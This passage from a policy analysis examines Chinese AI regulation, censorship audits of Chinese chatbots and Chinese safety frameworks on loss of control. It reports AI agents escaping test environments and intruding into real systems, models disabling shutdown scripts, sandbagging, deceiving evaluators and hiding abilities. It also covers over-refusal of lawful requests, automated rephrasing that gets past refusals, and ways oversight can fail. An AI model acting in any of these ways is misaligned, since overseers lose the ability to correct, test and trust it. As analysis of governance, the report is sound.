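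The final rules kept the ban on political content, and companies can largely comply with it by filtering questions, blocking answers and training models to refuse. The Party therefore gave up very little political control for the sake of growth when it softened the draft, despite the number of changes it made. The fines it removed were also small, with a maximum of about $15,000, too little to deter a company as large as Baidu.

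The exemption for research is the change that matters most to the control argument, but it may not have been a complete reversal. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covers research and development as well as public services. But the Chinese sentence can also mean developing or using such products to serve the public, and under that reading the draft would also have excluded purely internal research. The final text resolved the ambiguity by exempting this research.

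The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) says that the draft rules required all training data to comply with the state's information controls and reflect socialist values, which would have set companies back by months. It says the final rules applied those controls only to output the public could see. The draft's wording was a little weaker than the newspaper suggests. Article 4 applied socialist values to what a model generated, while Article 7 required training data to be lawful and accurate. Still, strict enforcement of Article 7 could have ruled out much of the foreign internet as training data and caused the delay the newspaper describes.

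Chinese scholars pressed for changes to the draft by holding roundtables and publishing specific amendments, and Baidu lobbied quietly, according to the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper on the cycles of Chinese AI policy. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI, titled her analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The weak economy added to the pressure. The final text cites the cybersecurity and data laws that the draft relied on, but adds the law on scientific and technological progress to its legal basis, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy.

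The dates make Elon Musk's visit look even less important. Sun and Zeng report in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May 2023. Musk arrived in Beijing a week later.

The draft listed writing malicious software among the misuses for which users should lose access to the service. The final text refers only to "illegal activities", which still covers most malware. Neither version requires developers to assess how well their models can write malware.

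### How the pre-release test works

The Interim Measures require a security assessment but don't explain how to pass it. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, published the details on 29 February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document set the criteria for the assessment under Article 17. A national standard based on it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

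The standard, GB/T 45654, is formally only recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates, but a provider that must pass the assessment would be unwise to ignore it. Its own English title uses "security" for *anquan*, according to a translator's note from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's translation uses "safety" instead, which may lead English readers to expect tests for runaway AI.

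The test goes roughly as follows.

1. *Check the training data.* The provider looks for illegal or inappropriate material in its sources. Under the October 2023 draft of the technical document, it had to blacklist any single source in which such material exceeded 5 percent, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.
2. *Write the questions.* That draft listed 31 risks in five categories, and the provider needs a bank of test questions that covers all 31. It also keeps a library of forbidden keywords for 17 of them and updates it weekly.
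3. *Test for refusals.* The provider collects at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and puts 300 of them to it. The model must refuse at least 95 percent.
4. *Test for excessive refusals.* The provider collects another 500 or more questions that the model should answer, and again tries 300. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent.
5. *File the results.* The provider completes its registration, and the CAC can check the model itself.

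The requirements for question banks, keywords and pass rates in steps 2 to 4 are taken from a summary of the national standard by Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor. On these figures, a chatbot can answer up to 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass the refusal test, and it can refuse up to 15 of the 300 legitimate questions and still pass the opposite test. The regulators want a product that people will use as well as one that avoids forbidden subjects, so a chatbot that refuses everything that sounds political would fail step 4.

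An allowance of 5 percent makes sense for censorship, because a chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one person, while a social media post can reach millions. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that this difference may explain why regulators have become more relaxed about chatbots.

The same allowance would make no sense for loss of control. Suppose an AI agent tried to copy itself to an outside server in 5 percent of its runs. A company that ran it a thousand times a day would face about 50 attempts daily, and a single success might leave the company unable to recall the agent. A list of questions wouldn't reveal much about such an agent either. A tester would have to give it tools, a realistic network and a reason to escape, then watch what it did.

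### The chatbots that waited

In 2023 these rules affected when products reached the public, and that year is the clearest case of Chinese companies delaying deployment until the state was ready. Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, about a month before the draft appeared, but only to invited users. The draft required companies to submit a security assessment before launching anything for the public, according to Ye's (2023) Reuters report, *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*. Eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval by 4 September, less than three weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, according to Sun and Zeng.

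Almost six months passed between Baidu's limited release and those reports of approval. For most of that time, the new rules were either a draft or a final text not yet in effect. A company that rushed out a chatbot in May would have had to obey only the older rules, but it would have annoyed the regulator that was about to assess it.

The wait probably had other causes besides regulation. Baidu had limited Ernie Bot to invited users before the draft existed, so the draft can't have caused that decision, although older content rules might have. A company with an unfinished product and too few chips would also want to start with a small audience.

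Even so, the delay kept chatbots from a large public audience, which meant less revenue and less feedback from users while China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent that June, so this was a bad time to hold back a promising industry. The state accepted these drawbacks to make sure it could control what chatbots said.

The 2023 rules delayed product launches but did little to slow technical progress, because companies could keep training better models while they waited for permission to launch them. The regulators also softened the training rules that threatened to slow that progress. The 2023 rules therefore do not show that China would halt the development of AGI, since a halt would stop the work that those rules allowed to continue.

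Chinese companies could also wait without losing many customers at home to an American rival. OpenAI did not accept registrations from users in China, and although ChatGPT logins went on sale on the shopping site Taobao, the government acted against platforms that offered them. A laboratory that stopped training frontier models would not have this protection, because American laboratories could continue.

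The 2023 delay also had a foreseeable end, because companies knew roughly what the CAC wanted and could prepare for it. A halt until somebody proves that AGI is controllable might last for decades, and nobody can yet describe the test that would end it. One premise of the control argument is that Beijing can make its leading AI companies hold a product back. The 2023 delay is good evidence for that, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would want those companies to stop development.

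### Enforcement and newer rules

Approvals rose once the system was running. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which connects the increase to regulators' growing confidence that developers can control their models' output. Specialised CAC teams had audited the models, paying particular attention to politically sensitive questions. But the increase could simply mean that more companies applied, and the pass rate can't be calculated without the number of failed applications.

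The rules still burden companies. Before listing its shares in Hong Kong, Zhipu warned investors about the burden of half a dozen or more AI-related regulations and said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant, The New York Times reported. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the newspaper that some influential technology companies have succeeded in changing draft policies. Yao Xu of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a think tank at Fudan University, says that officials consult industry before they start drafting.

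One contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* calls China's general approach "trigger-based regulation". The state lets a technology grow, often delays sweeping rules, and intervenes quickly once a problem becomes serious and visible. Companies have room to experiment but risk a sudden crackdown like the one that hit the technology sector after 2020.

Self-driving cars are an example of a limit on what AI does rather than on the content it produces. Chinese carmakers expected the government to approve certain autonomous systems in 2025 and had begun preparing to mass-produce cars with the necessary equipment. In March of that year, three university students died in a crash while using the assisted-driving mode of a Xiaomi car. Regulators responded by slowing the approvals, even though the state wanted to lead in the technology. This counts as a grade 2 limit,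 though a narrow one.

Such a system works tolerably well when accidents are small enough to learn from. A car crash leaves regulators in charge and gives them a reason to act, but losing control to an advanced AI might leave no one able to write the next rule. The approach would help only if smaller incidents came first and officials recognised them as warnings.

Some newer rules have extended the control of content. In March 2025 regulators adopted measures that, from that September, required providers to label AI-generated material with visible notices and hidden data in the file. These labels help people recognise fakes and could help the authorities trace them, but they do not stop an AI agent from leaving its operator's servers.

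The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, ranks above all of these measures. Its article on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article sets no limit on what companies may build. A general AI law might have set one, but the government put it off during the push to catch up with ChatGPT.

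The rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They grew out of worries that people would become addicted to companion chatbots or that the chatbots would encourage self-harm. The December 2025 draft barred companies from designing a companion to replace social interaction, and required them to build emotional profiles of users so they could step in when someone seemed at risk. In some cases a human operator would have to take over the conversation. Like the Interim Measures, the draft did not apply to research or to use inside a company.

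In 2023 the CAC had narrowed its general protection against addiction to cover only minors, so the companion rules restored protection for adults in one type of product. In response, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable custom human-like agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026). Regulators were evidently willing to protect users' mental health even if large companies withdrew features as a result. Chinese officials therefore also regulate for ordinary reasons that have little to do with the Party's hold on power or runaway AI.

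In response to DeepSeek's success in early 2025, provincial officials reportedly began screening the company's potential investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees gave up their passports. The Carnegie Endowment sees this as part of a pattern in which the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong. These measures control the people and secrets behind a valuable model, but they would not stop DeepSeek from building a more dangerous one.

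### Could the same machinery restrain dangerous AI?

China's binding rules put it firmly at grade 1 of the four grades of acceptance, with strict and enforceable limits on AI output. They contain little at grade 2. California's AI law goes further on catastrophic risks, because it makes companies plan for the possibility that a system could escape human control or cause a large number of deaths. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, comparing the two, told The New York Times that China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

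More hopefully, the same record suggests that China could adapt its existing system to advanced AI. Sheehan describes the registry as scaffolding that regulators can reuse. They built it for recommendation feeds, then extended it to deepfakes and chatbots. China already has a list of public AI services, a committee that writes tests for them, inspectors with a right to ask about training data, and companies that are used to seeking approval before a launch. If the leadership came to fear self-replicating agents, it could add a test for self-replication to a process that developers already know.

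China could plausibly do this, but the adjustments would have to be large. The present duties apply once a company offers a service to the public, which may be months after it has trained the model and started using it internally. A rule against loss of control would have to apply earlier, perhaps when a company starts a very large training run, and that would mean giving up the research exemption. Sun and Zeng note that one scholarly proposal, a model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, does not appear to limit its scope to public services.

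The inspectors would also need new skills. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little technical detail that the companies had to explain the algorithms in metaphors. The officials have since had several years of practice, mostly in checking whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers. Finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers is much harder, and a regulator that relied on the developer's own assessment could easily miss it.

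## Studies of whether AI strengthens authoritarian rule

The control argument depends on the assumption that advanced AI could threaten the Party's hold on power. Researchers have started to measure how AI affects authoritarian governments, but so far they have studied only systems that act only when instructed, such as face recognition and chatbots. Most of their results suggest that this kind of AI helps rulers, within limits.

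### Face recognition and protest

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of Chinese police, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether local unrest leads the police to buy face recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether they make the suppliers more inventive. The researchers measured unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, drawn from a global news database. To measure purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security bodies and face-recognition companies.

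Police bought more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest.

Places with more unrest might also be growing faster or have richer police forces, so the economists looked at unrest that local weather helped to predict. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, and it has no obvious direct effect on a police department's software budget. With this method, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

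Measuring the effect on later protest is harder. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that favours protest led to less of it where the police already owned more AI. In simplified form, their equation is:

unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × AI stock + *c* × (weather × AI stock)

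If *c* is negative, AI weakens the link between good protest weather and protest. The baseline estimates were 0.92 for *a* and −0.23 for *c*. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, one extra unit of favourable weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 units. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 units, a quarter less.

Police who had bought high-resolution cameras as well as AI cut the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no measurable difference. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as schools and hospitals, also had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that the findings only reflect well-run, modern local governments having fewer protests.

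The figure of a quarter is imprecise, though. The baseline estimate of *c* is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, although versions that account for population are significant at the usual 5 percent level. The weather was also close to random, unlike the distribution of police AI.

The suppliers benefited too. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of these products were for commercial customers. The company was also about three times as likely to start exporting. The economists acknowledge that they inferred the political motive from the timing of the contracts, and that most of these products were small advances. They don't claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

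In the crackdown on Ant Group and other technology companies, the Party gave up growth for political control. Buying face recognition for the police gave it both, so restricting this technology would reduce both. The argument that the Party would accept AI rules to keep control depends on a case where AI makes it less secure, and police face recognition seems to do the opposite.

### What repression hides from AI

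Rulers also want to know what people think, and AI may help less with that. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning could make the authoritarian habit of gathering all information in one place an advantage. Farrell (2023) rejects this in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Censorship stops opponents from organising, but it also leads everyone else to hide their opinions, so discontent can catch the government by surprise. This is why authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read.

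The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI has the same problem, because a censorship system learns to recognise dangerous speech from examples and frightened people produce few of them. He tested this on 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, using a Chinese social media company's model for scoring political sensitivity. An abstract of an early version, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased. According to Farrell, training on more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

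Foreign data can't completely solve the problem. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) points out that people on Weibo use puns and code words that rarely appear on Western platforms. AI therefore does the first scan, and human censors decide the ambiguous cases. New forms of protest can also escape detection, as when people held up blank sheets of paper to protest the zero-Covid policy.

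Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and would like the censors to fail, but he also describes how quickly they can act. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user who joked about it to a colleague found that the message had vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague.

Even with better data, the government would face what Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, calls "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. In a hypothetical city of 10 million people with 1,000 potential protest organisers, a low threshold might flag 99 percent of the organisers and 1 percent of everyone else. The system would catch 990 organisers, but it would also flag almost 100,000 harmless people, who would then have a grievance. A higher threshold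 might flag only about 1,000 harmless people but miss 400 organisers.

These findings are compatible with the results on face recognition. People can stop writing what they think more easily than they can hide their faces, so repression distorts data on opinions much more than data on who attended a protest. AI may help the police find a known critic but fail to detect anger among millions of people who say nothing.

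Yang's result may also apply less to large language models, which learn from text from all over the world. According to the abstract of *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, which Yang co-wrote, data from democracies are valuable for AI used in repression. One reader of Farrell's article doubted that the Party needs such data, because it has ruled since 1949 with the help of informants and local officials' reports.

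The information problem therefore limits how much AI helps the Party, but it gives the leadership little reason to restrain AI, because a government whose censorship software works badly will probably look for better software.

### What chatbots refuse to answer

Chatbots seem more threatening than cameras to a government that censors, because they write answers nobody has checked. But tests of Chinese models so far offer little support for the hope that chatbots will undermine dictatorships. That hope, which Truex describes in *will ai create permanent dictatorships*, is based on tools such as ChatGPT and Claude being hard to censor.

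*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages it had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

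The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when refusals were excluded. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Censored training data could explain some of this, since models can't repeat facts they weren't trained on. If it explained everything, the Chinese models should have refused much less often in English. All the models did refuse less often in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The latter gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general.

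Pan and Xu also compared older and newer models. ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and the three stricter ones came out afterwards. American models changed little over the same period. But ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its openness, and a single early model is very little evidence. Pan and Xu say their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. They also tested the models through programming interfaces, so they may have missed censorship in consumer apps, where a whole conversation can disappear.

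Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more precise experiment on ten models. They wrote 216 requests from imaginary citizens asking for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They varied whether the user wanted to organise people or only express an opinion, and whether the user supported or opposed the government. They also set the same request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the percentage of English requests that each group of models refused.

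| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi, for example, gave a user detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city to a Chinese one, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

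The Chinese models also refused 60 percent of requests to organise people but only 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. Even when the requests favoured the government, the models refused 54 percent of those to organise people and 24 percent of those to express support. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors left up much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

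However, the models were less selective than the human censors, refusing 42 percent of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. When the researchers asked the models only to classify such requests, three of the four recognised that 95 percent of them did not involve organising people. The developers may have made the models refuse too much because letting something forbidden through would hurt them more than annoying a user. Liu and colleagues note that such refusals deprive the Party of useful information about people's complaints.

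The models were about as reluctant to help organise people in Chinese as in English. The gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from 62 points in English to 20 in Chinese, partly because the models evaded more questions in Chinese. They gave evasive answers, such as suggestions to use official channels, to 23 percent of political requests in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals therefore underestimates the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek, which rarely refused outright but replaced critical material with official framing.

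Comparisons between Chinese and American models provide weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models were stricter than American ones specifically about politics. The gap between the two groups was 18 points larger for political requests than for equally harmful non-political ones, but with only eight models this could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.24). The American models were also more cautious about China than about other places. The experiment on place names is better evidence because it compares each model with itself.

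### What obedience on content does and doesn't prove

Neither study proves that regulation caused the refusals, but together with China's filing system they make it very likely that the state can shape what commercial models say. Pan and Xu also provide direct evidence, quoting the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan dropped questionable data sources and another company, 360, improved its blocking of politically sensitive text.

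Companies can censor a model at three stages, according to Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*. They can filter its training text, train the finished model to prefer some answers over others, or add hidden instructions and filters when people use it. The second stage resembles the training that makes Western models refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Complying with Beijing's censorship has therefore given Chinese companies plenty of practice with some AI safety tools.

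That practice may not be enough for an AI agent. An agent might receive an innocent task, such as reducing a company's computing costs, and do the harm in one of the hundred steps it takes to complete the task, without ever being asked a forbidden question it could refuse.

Even the refusals are easy to get around. Liu and colleagues used an automated program to rephrase requests that the models had refused, up to 64 times each. In English, the Chinese models eventually helped with 74.5 percent of these requests. The results are preliminary, and how often a model refused at first had almost no relation to how well it resisted rephrasing. A censor can tolerate this, since most people won't try 64 times. But an agent beyond human control would look for ways around its restrictions itself, without needing a person to run such a program.

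The audit of DeepSeek found that the model's written reasoning and final answer differed most on politically sensitive prompts, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to act. If training changes mainly the answer, an inspector who reads only answers may learn little about what the model has worked out. Censors need to check only the answer, but an inspector worried about loss of control would also need to know what the model is planning.

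*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the censorship in DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 persisted across languages and passed into smaller models trained to imitate R1. This suggests that at least part of the censorship is in the model itself rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

A restriction can remain in copies of a model and still be removed deliberately. Ball and Hackemann say that developers can train away changes made after the main training, but that a model that never saw a fact can't state it until someone supplies it. A foreign company could therefore probably make an open-weight Chinese model discuss Tiananmen if the model had already learned about it. The company might also be able to undo training against dangerous behaviour, and the Party couldn't stop a user abroad from doing so.

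### Other governments

If the desire for political control led to AI safety rules, authoritarian governments should tend to have stricter ones than democracies. They do seem more eager to control content. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of governments in Vietnam, Russia, Thailand, Belarus and Iran, among others, intervening in AI models or trying to build ones that match their political agenda. Democracies do some of this too. The same paper describes the Trump administration pressuring American companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models.

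Audits also find differences between models from different countries, but these differences are weak evidence about the effects of law. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. It found refusals or omissions across the models, mostly suited to the developer's home audience. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 prominent people. It found that models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West favored different people. The slant of a Gulf model could come from local culture and language without any government order.

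Safety rules don't follow the same pattern. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. China's binding rules are much stricter on political speech but contain little about loss of control. The reported interventions in Vietnam and Russia also concern what models say, and are not evidence that either government has done more than Europe to prevent loss of control.

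This is a crude test. Russia and Vietnam have no company at the frontier of AI, so their governments have much less to restrain, and weak safety rules there would be little evidence of how autocrats see the danger. Only in China and the United States would restraint seriously hurt a leading industry, and two cases can't establish a general rule. Still, nothing in the comparison suggests that authoritarian rule by itself produces limits on what AI can do.

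In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six surveillance systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. One such feature was human oversight that existed on paper but that the people using the system failed to carry out. A Chinese rule that keeps a human in charge of an AI agent could fail in the same way.

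### Does AI help or threaten the Party?

On present evidence, AI helps the Party more than it threatens it. Face recognition seems to reduce protest, and chatbots have proved controllable enough for the Party. The information problem makes AI less useful, but the studies of it don't show that the Party would be safer without AI. For current systems, then, the wish for political control gives the leadership a reason to censor AI and buy more of it, but hardly any reason to slow it down.

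All of this evidence comes from systems that act when someone uses them, so it is still largely an open question how authoritarian rule would fare with an AI that could pursue its own plans after its operators had tried to stop it. Some of today's benefits could become weaknesses. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This saves money as long as the software follows instructions, but the state would have fewer people to send out if the software stopped doing so.

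## Chinese policy documents on AI escaping human control

The research on AI and repression barely covers AI escaping human control, but Chinese officials have written about it since 2024, mainly in the Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 publishes the framework under the CAC's guidance. It has released three editions, each in September, and companies are not legally required to follow any of them.

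### The 2024 and 2025 editions

TC260 released the first edition on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 wrote it partly to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's diplomatic programme on AI. TC260 therefore had foreign readers in mind from the start.

The drafters imagined that a future AI that copied itself and sought power might also gather outside resources, become self-aware and compete with people for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that they listed self-aware AI among AI's indirect effects on society, alongside job losses, data centres' electricity use, and students who rely on AI too much to be creative. It compares the first edition to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

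TC260 had raised self-replication even earlier, in a February 2024 version of its security requirements for chatbots (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The committee told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps to make biological or chemical weapons. But the 31 risks in the national standard that followed in 2025 concern content, discrimination, fair trading, individual rights and reliability, and more than a year after the committee's warning, developers still had no duty to test for self-replication.

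The second edition, of 15 September 2025, described a more sudden danger. AI might make an unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and only then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. Trigger-based regulation, which waits for a visible problem, would cope badly with such a leap. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

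In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. But the Chinese texts don't always use "loss of control" to mean AI escaping human control. The second edition also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger there is that someone could get weapons instructions from an obedient chatbot, so counting how often the phrase appears would exaggerate the concern about AI escaping human control.

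### Rules for agents

In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand its user and delete emails or essential production data. Zhang and colleagues recount that central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. The restriction limited what AI could do and must have slowed some offices that wanted to automate their work, but it applied only to state organisations and did not require developers to build agents differently.

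The joint opinions that three agencies issued in May 2026 deal with how companies build AI agents. They list "operational loss of control" alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Given the other risks listed, the term probably refers more to an agent that goes wrong during a task, such as one that deletes all the emails in an inbox it was supposed to tidy, than to a machine that seeks power.

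For example, an agent that books a company's travel might start buying tickets nobody asked for. To detect, block and recover from this improper behaviour, the developer's software should flag the unusual payments, let a person step in, cut the agent off from the company's credit card and cancel the tickets. The agencies also want users to know what an agent has decided on its own, and to keep the final decision.

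These are sensible precautions against an ordinary malfunction, but they all depend on someone noticing the problem in time, which is much harder if the agent hides what it is doing. The user's final decision could also become a formality, because an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and a busy person who has to approve each one will soon approve them all without reading.

*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from AI Safety in China, summarises a 90-page technical report on AI agents by TC260. The report covers 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on how far an agent may act alone and ways for people to interrupt it. These proposals suggest some worry about agents escaping human control.

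### Two escapes and a third edition

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August Kimi K3 escaped from its British test environment.

A Chinese state-directed outlet covered the July intrusion prominently, in strong but technical language, without suggesting any new policy, according to ChinaTalk's *china on the hugging face incident*. Anquan Neican, a cybersecurity think tank, concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence. ChinaTalk guessed that such threats were not yet a top priority for decision-makers.

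On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, the regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass test environments, get around safety boundaries and attack external production systems. This closely matches what happened in July. Wang was referring to the models' actions rather than the content they produce.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September. The CAC's own data and technology centre helped to draft it, according to Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The 2024 edition discussed what AI might do one day. The preface to the third edition says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control.

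The most striking new passage says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse a user's instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working after an order to shut down. Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of isolation to improve their scores and intruded into real systems.

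TC260 lists this behaviour in its first group of risks, which covers flaws in models themselves, though it also lists escape from human control among AI's wider effects on society. It says that if a model can fake its results or resist being turned off, regulators can no longer be sure that people can interrupt it or that safety tests are valid. Few sceptics of AI safety would make so strong a claim. But TC260 relies on "industry reports" for these cases, not on tests by the Chinese state.

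| Edition | New material on loss of control | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control | Mostly general goals and principles |
| September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first | A principle of preventing loss of control, and a call for countries to agree on how to deal with it |
| September 2026 | Models have deceived testers and resisted shutdown, and AI shows signs of improving itself | A scheme for managing agents, and five levels of risk |

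The scheme for agents is the most practical part. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary on the document, compares the scheme to a personnel department. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions its job requires, and it needs a person's approval for high-risk operations. When operators retire an agent, they revoke its credentials and end any processes still running. An operator who followed the scheme would have a much better chance of stopping a misbehaving agent. But the scheme doesn't limit how capable the underlying model may be, and if a model hid its abilities during testing, its permissions would be based on false information.

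The shutdown examples are plainly about technology escaping from people, so OhmyNews draws too neat a contrast when it also argues that Americans worry about this while China worries about technology escaping from the order of state and society. But the document does mix the two concerns. It puts content that threatens state ideology on the same list of risks as autonomous cyberattacks, and it counts other countries' export controls as a security risk inherent in AI. It also calls the promotion of AI innovation and development the "first priority" of AI safety governance, so it is not a plan for slowing AI development.

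### From guidance to a mandatory standard

A company that ignores the Framework may still face consequences. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use the text as a yardstick for measuring companies (interview reproduced in 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He added that companies that follow it can win customers' trust.

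Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that regular, specialised testing was still missing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safety guardrails, the national radio site 央广网 reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). If officials can't routinely test guardrails, they will find it hard to punish a company whose guardrails are weak.

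Other parts of the state are building such tests. In February 2026 CAICT, a think tank under MIIT, added tests for self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its AI safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore.

China has also begun drafting the mandatory standard for agent safety. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. It is illegal to sell a product that fails a mandatory standard, so this one could make the advice in the May opinions binding.

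How much this achieves depends on what the standard measures. Drafters could ask for a documented shutdown procedure, which any company could easily write, or they could have a testing laboratory order the agent to stop mid-task and fail it if it continues. They also have to decide which agents to cover. China's mandatory standards govern products and services, so they might not cover an agent that a developer uses only for its own research, much as the Interim Measures don't cover in-house models. This gap would matter because AI that improves AI is likely to appear first in the developers' own laboratories.

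### Emergency plans without a tripwire

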